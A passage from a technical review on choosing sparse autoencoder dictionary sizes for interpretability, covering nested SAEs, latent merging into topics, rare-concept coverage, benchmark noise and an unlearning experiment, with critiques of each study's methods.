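The researcher still has to choose the prefix sizes, and this choice determines which concepts are protected from absorption. If a parent and its child both fall within the smallest prefix, every reconstruction that includes one includes the other, so training favours absorption as it does in an ordinary SAE. The same happens if both fall between the same two neighbouring sizes. A smaller first prefix separates more parents from their children but increases hedging. In Bussmann and colleagues' tests, three prefixes gave better reconstruction than five but more absorption. Ten gave slightly less absorption than five, with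 much worse reconstruction and explanations. Drawing the sizes at random during training worked about as well as fixing them, with small losses on some tests.

They also tried weighting each prefix by the number of latents it added, which made absorption worse, and concluded that equal weights are important. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Chanin and colleagues' result. With their usual five sizes, the smallest prefix would get about a seventeenth of the largest weight under that rule, but about a third under the 0.75 rule.

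### Distilling a compact core

A nested dictionary of 65,000 latents is still far too long to read. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to extract a short list of latents that a researcher could reuse in new SAEs. Their procedure repeats the following cycle:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE in which a small core of latents belongs to every prefix.
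2. Score each latent in the smallest reconstruction by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the language model's loss changes along its decoder direction. Use a high percentile of this score over many tokens.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90 per cent of the total score.
4. Start again with these as the core. Copy and freeze their encoder directions, and reset everything else to random values.

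After seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two cycles. New SAEs built around this core matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, especially absorption, but their explanation scores fell sharply at the lowest L0. The main version exempts the core from the limit on active latents, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but a version without the exemption showed similar trends.

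The number 197 depends on the 90 per cent threshold, the size of the smallest prefix and L0, so it is not an estimate of how many concepts the model has. Many latents survived from cycle to cycle with 160 or 320 active, but few did with 80 or fewer. Survival is also weaker evidence than reappearance across seeds, because each cycle starts with frozen copies of the previous core, so training doesn't have to find those directions again. As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling froze 197 random directions, and training soon stopped using them, which shows that the distilled directions are better than random ones. Comparison with a core taken from a single Matryoshka SAE would have been a harder test, and would have shown whether seven rounds of training were worthwhile.

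### Merging the components of a mixture

Statisticians have long had a reason to merge after fitting, because a single cluster that doesn't have the shape of a normal distribution takes several normal components to describe. Baudry, Raftery and colleagues (2010), in *Combining Mixture Components for Clustering*, therefore treat the number of components and the number of clusters as separate questions. They choose the components by BIC and then merge them two at a time. Each merger is the one that most reduces the entropy

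$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{k} t_{ik}\log t_{ik}$$

where t_ik is the probability that point i came from cluster k. A point that could equally well belong to either of two components adds 0.69 to the sum, and a point that belongs to one of them with 99 per cent probability adds only 0.06. After a merger the two probabilities add up, so the doubt between them disappears. The procedure therefore merges the components that overlap most. The fitted distribution stays the same throughout, so the likelihood can't help choose where to stop.

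In one simulation, Baudry and colleagues drew 600 points from six components, four of which formed two crosses. BIC correctly chose six components. Merging the two components of one cross reduced the entropy from 122 to 41, and merging those of the other reduced it to 5. Only three points were then in the wrong cluster. An automatic rule based on a bend in the entropy curve chose four clusters in 95 of 100 repetitions.

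They then fitted the same data with components that couldn't tilt and so had the wrong shape for the data. BIC now chose ten components, as expected from Cai and colleagues' theorem, yet merging down to four gave almost the same clusters as before. Merging can therefore compensate for badly shaped components. But the entropy curve now bent most clearly at eight clusters and only faintly at four, which made it harder to tell when to stop merging.

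Hennig (2010), in *Methods for merging Gaussian mixture components*, explains why no rule can settle this from the data alone. The same distribution is compatible with any grouping of its components, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a cluster. For example, if two equally common normal components have means three standard deviations apart, their combined distribution has two peaks, and an analyst who looks for separate peaks would keep both components. But about 7 per cent of points would be assigned to the wrong component, so an analyst who tolerates only 5 per cent would merge them.

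The entropy rule doesn't transfer to SAEs. In the base64 dictionary with one combined latent per kind, only one latent is active at a time, so there is no uncertainty for merging to reduce. The rule would also treat a parent and child that are correctly active together as overlapping components and merge them first. Merging latents therefore requires a different measure of similarity.

### Merging latents into topics

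Girrbach and Akata, who derived the SAE objective from a topic model, use words for this purpose. They train an SAE on embeddings of whole documents, freeze it, and learn a word distribution for every latent by fitting

$$P(w\mid\text{document})=\pi P_0(w)+(1-\pi)\sum_k\theta_k B_{k,w}$$

Here θ_k is latent k's share of the document's total activation, and B_{k,w} is the probability of word w under that latent. P₀ is the word's overall frequency, which gets a fixed weight π of 0.3 so that the latents don't have to account for common words. For images, the words come from automatic captions.

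Each latent's position in the word-embedding space is then the average of the embeddings of its most likely words. The k-means algorithm sorts the latents into any number of groups, giving more weight to frequent latents. Each group becomes a merged topic, whose word distribution is the average of its members' distributions, weighted by how active they are. Suppose a group has two latents. If one has an average share of 0.03 and gives "goal" a probability of 0.10, and the other has a share of 0.01 and gives it 0.02, the merged topic gives "goal" a probability of 0.08. Going from 50 topics to 500 requires repeating the grouping but not training a new SAE.

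Girrbach and Akata compared the merged topics with eight neural topic models on five text and three image collections. They used a language model to find intruder words and to rate, from 0 to 100, how well each topic's top 20 words belonged together. Diversity is the average distance between the words of different topics. The table gives averages over the collections, with the best competing model for each entry.

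| | Text, 50 topics | Text, 500 topics | Images, 50 topics | Images, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders found, merged latents | 54.3% | 40.5% | 42.6% | 36.5% |
| Intruders found, best competitor | 44.6% | 31.8% | 42.3% | 31.1% |
| Coherence rating, merged latents | 77.3 | 71.2 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| Coherence rating, best competitor | 70.2 | 59.6 | 80.4 | 74.1 |
| Diversity, merged latents | 3.67 | 3.57 | 3.70 | 3.53 |
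| Diversity, best competitor | 3.87 | 3.70 | 3.94 | 3.83 |

The merged latents give more coherent but somewhat less diverse topics on average, and several competitors were more diverse on images. The merged latents' lead in average coherence is partly due to competitors failing on some datasets, which the merged latents never did. For example, with 500 topics, intruders were found more often in CombinedTM's topics than in the merged latents on newsgroup posts (43 against 37 per cent) and restaurant reviews (43 against 38), but CombinedTM scored at chance level on film reviews and tweets.

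Coherent topics can still fit the documents badly. When a topic was active in a document, the language model rated it relevant to that document only 38 per cent of the time for the merged latents and 29 per cent for the best competitor.

### What merging leaves open

Merging handles splitting well. Adding the activations of the three base64 latents gives a unit that activates equally on all base64 text, which is the general latent that the large dictionary lacked. But merging can't undo hedging, because if the large dictionary has one latent for two concepts, every group of latents contains both concepts or neither. The dictionary therefore still has to be wide enough, and trained well enough, to separate all the concepts the researcher will later want to distinguish.

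Merging latents only partly repairs absorption. In Gemma 2 2B, the "starts with S" group can cover all words that start with S only if it includes the latent for "short", but by meaning that latent belongs with latents about size. K-means puts each latent in exactly one group, and clustering on word embeddings would probably put "short" with size, leaving it out of the "starts with S" group.

The number of groups is also a new K, and the best value again depends on the test. On Girrbach and Akata's text collections, intruder detection was best with 50 topics, the coherence rating with 100, and relevance to the documents with 500, the largest number they tried. With merging, though, a researcher can look at several values in an afternoon, or keep them all, because every broad topic still lists the latents it came from. Girrbach and Akata made all these topics from dictionaries of 3,072 latents,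 so they didn't test whether merging a larger dictionary would produce better topics.

### Topics in a tree

Hierarchical topic models build the broad and narrow levels into the model. In the best-known one, hierarchical LDA, the topics form a tree. Each document follows a path from the root to a leaf, and each of its words comes from one of the topics on that path. At each fork, the model assigns the document to a branch by the same rule that assigns data points to clusters in a Dirichlet process, so the number of topics can grow with the collection. In the original version, the analyst fixes the tree's depth.

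A broad topic in such a tree has its own word distribution, whereas a merged topic is only the average of its parts. A document can use a narrow topic only if the broader ones above it are also available. This is stricter than a Matryoshka SAE, where nested training orders the latents by prefix but doesn't assign them parents. Bussmann and colleagues had to infer those relationships afterwards from which latents were active together. They found, for example, a general latent for sports teams with narrower ones for rankings and headlines.

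The tree's strictness is also a weakness. The report on the Hearst Foundation's gifts draws on arts, budgets and education, but a single path can't pass through three separate branches. A Matryoshka SAE can activate latents for all three topics at once, and a latent can have several parents. Girrbach and Akata suggest that nested SAEs could lead to hierarchical topic models for embeddings, but their derivation assumes that topics contribute independently, and they leave that extension to future work.

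## Choosing for a purpose when the tests disagree

Researchers who train nested dictionaries or merge latents still have to choose the size of the full dictionary, and the tests described so far can each give a different answer. Topic modellers have the same problem when choosing K, the number of topics, and simulations show how much the choice can depend on the criterion they use.

### Four criteria for K

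Bystrov and colleagues fitted LDA to three real collections, dropped topics that were too similar, and generated artificial documents from the rest. They therefore knew the right K for each collection: 38 for long economics papers, 12 for conference abstracts and 70 for short technology news items. They then fitted LDA to 500 artificial versions of each collection at many values of K and let four criteria choose:

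- the singular BIC described earlier
- the lowest average similarity between topics
- the highest UMass coherence
- OpTop, which measures how well the model reproduces each document's word counts

The table gives the median choice.

| Criterion | Economics papers, K = 38 | Abstracts, K = 12 | News, K = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular BIC | 40 | 12 | 66 |
| Topic similarity | 55 | 9 | 64 |
| UMass coherence | 50 | 2 | 81 |
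| OpTop | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| Largest K tried | 58 | 32 | 90 |

OpTop has no penalty for complexity and chose a number of topics near the top of the range every time, much as reconstruction error favors large dictionaries for SAEs. Coherence sometimes chose too many topics and sometimes too few. Singular BIC did best overall, but the simulation suits it, because an LDA model with clearly distinct topics generated the documents. It may do worse on real text, as Cai and colleagues' theorem suggests.

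The errors also have different consequences. For the abstracts, OpTop's 32 topics included all 12 true ones, but only 38 per cent of the 32 matched a true topic. An analyst who must not overlook a theme would still prefer that result. Coherence chose only two topics and missed the other ten, but both were real, so an analyst who needs every topic to be real would prefer its choice.

Many analysts plot several criteria and then read the topics. Schulze, Wiegrebe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Topic-Metadata Relationships with the STM*, did this for tweets by German members of parliament. They plotted held-out likelihood, coherence, exclusivity (how far a topic's words belong to it alone) and a measure of unexplained variation for models with 5 to 40 topics, in steps of five. Both 15 and 20 looked good, and they chose 15 because models with fewer topics are easier to interpret. Repeating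 the main analysis with 20 topics would show whether the conclusions depend on that choice.

### Why the aim matters

Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that a data set has no single correct clustering, because people cluster data for different reasons. One of the paper's examples is a mixture of five normal distributions that has four peaks and three separate regions of high density. Each of these counts is the right number of clusters under a reasonable definition.

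Hennig distinguishes realist aims from constructive ones. A biologist who sorts animals into species has a realist aim, because the groups should reflect something that exists independently of the sorting. A company that divides its customers into market segments has a constructive aim, and the segments can be useful even if there are no gaps between them. Different aims call for different properties. If one image has to stand for each group in a database, every member should be close to the group's centre. Animals of the same species can differ a great deal, so a method that penalises large differences within a group would split the species. Properties can also conflict, since stability is often easier to achieve with fewer clusters than are needed to make the groups homogeneous.

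Some clusterings are still better than others. Once researchers have said which properties they need, the data determine how well each clustering provides them. But even researchers who aim to find real clusters have to choose. Social classes, for instance, can be defined by ownership, occupation, wealth or who mixes with whom, and each definition may pick out something real.

An interpretability researcher has a realist aim if they want to know which concepts a network uses, and a constructive aim if they want readable labels for a set of documents. SAE researchers have an advantage over most people who cluster data because they can change a latent and see how the network's output changes, but they still have to decide which changes matter.

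Hennig's approach is also a reason not to combine the tests into one score. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) keeps aspects of quality separate so that users can see what each clustering achieves. If a researcher averaged explained variance, stability and interpretability for each size in a sweep, the weights would largely determine which size scored best.

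### Listing rare concepts

A very large dictionary is most justified when the purpose is to find rare concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how rare a concept can be before a dictionary no longer has a latent for it. They used three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and between 100 and 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they gave Claude a short prompt that ended with that word, took the five most active latents and had Claude write explanations of them. A person then judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept.

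Common concepts almost always had a latent, and very rare ones almost never did. In all three dictionaries, the chance that a concept had a latent passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The last column of the table below uses that rule.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents | Even chance of a latent for a concept seen about once in |
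|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but reaches concepts only about 11 times as rare, because most of its latents are dead. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to reach a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If 65 per cent of its latents were dead, as in their largest SAE, it would need almost three billion in total.

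Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. The reconstruction may still contain a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City, but someone looking through the list of latents would not find one for the city.

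The rule comes from one layer of one model, and the frequencies come from a text search that counts the verb "lead" as the metal. It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text or in Claude's matters, because the two texts were very similar. If the SAE's training text matters, a researcher interested in rare diseases could train a much smaller dictionary on medical text, where those diseases are mentioned more often.

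A larger dictionary also needs more training to learn rare concepts. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples, the number of training tokens has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Gao and colleagues estimate that the number of tokens needed for reconstruction error to level off grows more slowly, by a factor of about 4.5 for a tenfold increase in size. A run that stops at that point may therefore be too short for the rarest concepts. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) explains why rare concepts take so long to learn. Under plain gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent is active, so a concept that is 100 times rarer is learned 100 times more slowly. The paper's method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to offset this. On artificial data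 with as many latents as true features, it detected the rarest quarter of the features better than any of the standard SAEs tested.

A large dictionary also clutters the list by splitting concepts into several latents. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest. But the two larger SAEs also had earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. For this purpose, missing a concept is usually worse than finding it split, because a researcher can merge the latents afterwards.

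### Probing for a known concept

Someone who already knows which concept to look for needs one or a few latents that track it reliably. A wider dictionary has more candidates and less hedging, but absorption makes its general latents more likely to have exceptions. These effects seem to roughly cancel out. Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs with between 16,384 and 524,288 latents on Gemma 2 2B and tested them on 113 classification tasks. The accuracy of the best single latent rose by only about 0.6 percentage points across this range for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. For BeFOND, it rose from 77.1 to 78.9 per cent, so the plateau depends partly on the training method.

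The SAEs were each trained on 50 million tokens, which is very little for the widest. But a Gemma Scope SAE of the same width, trained on 8 billion tokens, scored 77.4 per cent, no better than the widest Matryoshka SAE. Longer training may therefore not change the results much, although the two SAEs differ in design.

If labelled examples are available, an SAE is probably the wrong tool. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show this in *SynthSAEBench*, using artificial data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. To imitate language, they made some features far more common than others, correlated some features with each other, and arranged 10,880 features in trees in which a child is active only when its parent is. The best SAE detected features with an F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the true labels scored 0.97.

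Language models show the same pattern. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites earlier work in which ordinary logistic regression beat SAE-based probes, even with scarce or badly labelled data, and prompting steered models better than SAEs did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found similar results on a safety-related task and announced in 2025 that it was giving SAE research a lower priority, though the company still published a technical paper that year on Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its SAE collection. SAEs remain more useful for discovering unlabelled concepts than for detecting labelled ones, and discovery favours larger dictionaries.

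### How small a difference the benchmarks can detect

*SynthSAEBench* doesn't show which dictionary size is best, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train all their SAEs with 4,096 latents. They chose a number well below the 16,384 features in their data because a real language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. But the data would be good for testing a rule for choosing the size, since a researcher could check whether the chosen dictionary recovers more features than the others. Their results already show that reconstruction would be a bad rule for choosing between designs. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active latents one at a time, explained the most variance but were poor at recovering features.

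For language models, researchers have to rely on indirect scores, and Chanin tested how reliable these are. In one test, Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope SAE, with about 65,000 latents, five times with different random seeds, so any variation came from the benchmark. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single scores that is unlikely to be noise.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
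|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Changing one attribute (RAVEL, "cause" score) | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Removing a spurious association (SCR), 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disturbing one probe but not others (TPP), 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Vafaii and colleagues found a gain of 0.006 from a 32-fold increase in width. That is just large enough to detect with the 113 data sets, but the older test with five would have missed it. These detection thresholds don't account for differences between training runs, so a real comparison of sizes needs a larger margin.

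Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in their number of nested levels, using three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the others were two versions of probing on the 113 data sets and RAVEL's overall score. On several scores, a different variant did best with each seed. The variants all had the same width, so the experiment didn't test how well the scores distinguish a dictionary from one twice as large. Even so, the results mean that a small lead in a single run is no reason to choose a size.

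SCR and TPP have worse problems than noise. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, so they would rate a barely trained SAE above a fully trained one. On data from *SynthSAEBench*, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using either metric, so they are a poor basis for choosing a dictionary size, even if a sweep shows a clear peak.

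### Summarising a collection

A summary is useful only if someone can read it, so the number of topics has to stay in the tens or low hundreds, whatever the size of the dictionary. Merging latents into topics lets the two numbers be chosen separately. Girrbach and Akata, for example, made between 50 and 500 topics from 3,072 latents. The dictionary then only has to be fine enough to capture the distinctions a reader may want.

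The size of the collection also roughly limits how much detail is useful. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a summary doesn't need a concept that appears in only one. If Templeton and colleagues' rule carried over from tokens to documents, about 1,000 live latents would be enough to reach concepts that appear in ten documents. Nobody has tested this, but it suggests that an SAE trained on whole documents can be far smaller than one meant to catalogue a language model's concepts. Coherence scores and readers' judgements are also much more relevant to summarizing a collection than to finding out what a network uses, for which they are weak evidence.

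### Changing behaviour: an unlearning experiment

To change what a model does, a researcher needs latents whose removal has the intended effect and few others. In a narrow dictionary, a single latent may combine the target with something worth keeping. Widening the dictionary may spread the target over so many latents that switching off a few has little effect, and Chanin and colleagues' letter-swapping test did work better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000.

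Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested sizes directly. Unlearning means making a model lose some specified knowledge while it keeps the rest. They taught four language models facts about invented authors, then tried to make each model forget individual authors. For every layer of every model, they trained SAEs of five sizes, from 4,096 latents (4K) to 65,536 (64K). The procedure for each author was:

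1. Subtract each latent's average activation on text about the other authors from its average activation on text about this one.
2. Select the 50, 100, 200 or 500 latents with the largest difference.
3. Weaken each selected latent by an amount that grows with its difference, so that the latent with the largest difference keeps about 2 per cent of its activation and the one with the smallest is unchanged.
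4. Divide the rise in the model's loss on text about this author by the rise on text about the others.

They call the result selectivity. A value of 1 means the intervention harms both kinds of text equally. The table gives averages over all layers with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 ± 0.08 | 2.55 ± 0.08 | 1.08 ± 0.03 | 3.08 ± 0.13 |
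| 8K | 2.27 ± 0.08 | 2.60 ± 0.08 | 1.10 ± 0.03 | 3.57 ± 0.15 |
| 16K | 2.17 ± 0.10 | 2.62 ± 0.19 | 4.32 ± 0.28 | 4.35 ± 0.38 |
| 32K | 2.06 ± 0.11 | 2.92 ± 0.19 | 5.18 ± 0.29 | 4.63 ± 0.29 |
| 64K | 2.03 ± 0.12 | 3.48 ± 0.86 | 5.52 ± 0.25 | 6.06 ± 0.38 |

Hatua and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries help in larger models and do little or nothing in smaller ones, but other things changed along with dictionary size down each column. They didn't match L0 across sizes or report it. The penalty coefficient stayed fixed for Llama, but for the GPT-2 models it fell in inverse proportion to dictionary size. The penalty also applied to the mean activation. If that is the mean over all latents, the penalty on a given activation was 16 times smaller at 64K than at 4K in Llama, and 256 times smaller in GPT-2, so the larger dictionaries may have been much less sparse. The number of weakened latents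 also didn't grow with the dictionary, and 500 latents are 12 per cent of the smallest dictionary but less than 1 per cent of the largest.

Another problem is that they compare the intervention with the original model, not with a model that runs on the SAE's reconstructions with nothing weakened. Suppose that inserting the SAE raises the loss by 1.0 on all text, and that weakening the latents adds 0.5 for the target author and 0.1 for the others. Selectivity is then 1.5/1.1, or about 1.4. If a larger dictionary reconstructs better and inserting it adds only 0.1, selectivity becomes 0.6/0.2, or 3, although the latents are no more specific. If most of the damage came from reconstruction, selectivity would be close to 1, as it is in GPT-2 Large at 4K and 8K. They also trained the SAEs only on text about authors the models were meant to remember, so reconstruction may be worse on the target authors,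 and the extra error could count as forgetting.

Hatua and colleagues' explanation is that larger dictionaries separate the latents active on the target author from those active on the others. Their measurements support this only weakly. In GPT-2 Large, selectivity quadrupled between 8K and 16K, while the overlap between the two sets of latents fell only from 0.89 to 0.87. In Llama, selectivity rose from 4.35 to 6.06 between 16K and 64K, though the overlap barely changed.

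### Choosing a size from the table

A simple way to choose is to take the smallest size whose interval overlaps that of the best one. This avoids paying for extra latents that bring no clear benefit. Taking the table at face value, the rule gives:

- **GPT-2 Small:** 4K, which has the highest score.
- **GPT-2 Large:** 32K. Its interval runs from 4.89 to 5.47, and that of 64K from 5.27 to 5.77. At 16K the interval ends at 4.60, too low to overlap.
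- **Llama:** 64K, since no other interval reaches 5.68, where that of 64K begins. But 64K is also the largest size in the sweep, so the best size may be larger still. The sweep needs to continue to 128K and 256K.
- **GPT-2 Medium:** 4K, but only because the interval at 64K is so wide. It begins at 2.62, and the interval at 4K ends at 2.63.

The result for GPT-2 Medium shows a weakness of the rule, which favours small dictionaries when the best score is noisy. It would be better to test the difference between scores directly. The difference between 64K and 4K is 0.93, with a margin of 0.86 if the two scores are independent, which suggests a real gain. But the gain disappears when Hatua and colleagues compute selectivity from median perplexities instead of averaging the individual ratios. Selectivity is then 2.5 at 4K and 2.4 at 64K, so a few extreme ratios probably raised the average. No size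 is clearly best for this model, and more runs would help more than refining the rule.

Selectivity also doesn't show how much other knowledge the model loses. In Llama, the median perplexity on text about the other authors rose by 3.0 at 4K, 9.5 at 16K and 23.8 at 64K. Someone willing to accept a rise of at most 10 would have to choose 16K, although 64K is far more selective. It would be fairer to adjust the strength of the intervention at each size until the damage to other knowledge is equal and then compare how much the model forgets.

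### Checking the choice against stability and matching

The intervals don't cover differences between training runs, because Hatua and colleagues trained only one SAE for each model, layer and size. For GPT-2 Large, a researcher could retrain the 32K and 64K dictionaries with a few seeds and repeat the procedure, including selecting the latents. If selectivity varies between seeds by more than the 0.34 difference between the two sizes, there is no reason to prefer the larger dictionary.

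Gerasimov and colleagues found that different runs can divide the same region in different ways, so the selected latents may change from seed to seed while selectivity stays the same. The intervention would then be reproducible and the researcher could keep 32K, but couldn't claim to have found the model's own latent for a particular author. For a list of concepts, where individual latents are the result, the same instability would be a good reason to drop the latents that don't reappear in other runs.

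Matching latents across dictionaries can help when two sizes score about equally. If the latents selected at 64K are mostly fragments of those selected at 32K, the smaller dictionary has the same information in fewer latents, and the larger one may do better once the researcher weakens more latents. If many have no counterpart at 32K, the smaller dictionary lacks something specific to the author, and 64K is worth reconsidering even though the intervals overlap. The evidence that larger dictionaries keep the features in smaller ones is fairly encouraging. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that SAEs of increasing size recovered a growing set of stable features in two embedding models.

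The last check needs new data, because a researcher who has compared five sizes, four numbers of latents and dozens of layers will find some combination that looks good by luck. Hennig also recommends confirming results on fresh data when the first analysis has shaped the method. Here, that means choosing the size with one set of authors and measuring selectivity on another.

### What to report

Readers can judge a choice of dictionary size, and reuse it for another purpose, if the researcher reports:

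- the purpose, the score that decided the choice, and whether the researcher settled on that score before or after seeing the results
- every size in the sweep, including those that failed, and whether the chosen size was the largest
- L0, explained variance, the number of live latents and the number of training tokens at each size
- the deciding score at each size with an interval, and whether the interval covers different training runs or only repeated scoring of one SAE
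- intended effects and side effects separately, as well as any ratio between them
- the result of a simpler method, such as a linear probe, and for interventions the result of inserting the SAE without changing any latents
- how many of the latents behind the main conclusions return in other runs, and what they correspond to at the next size down and the next size up
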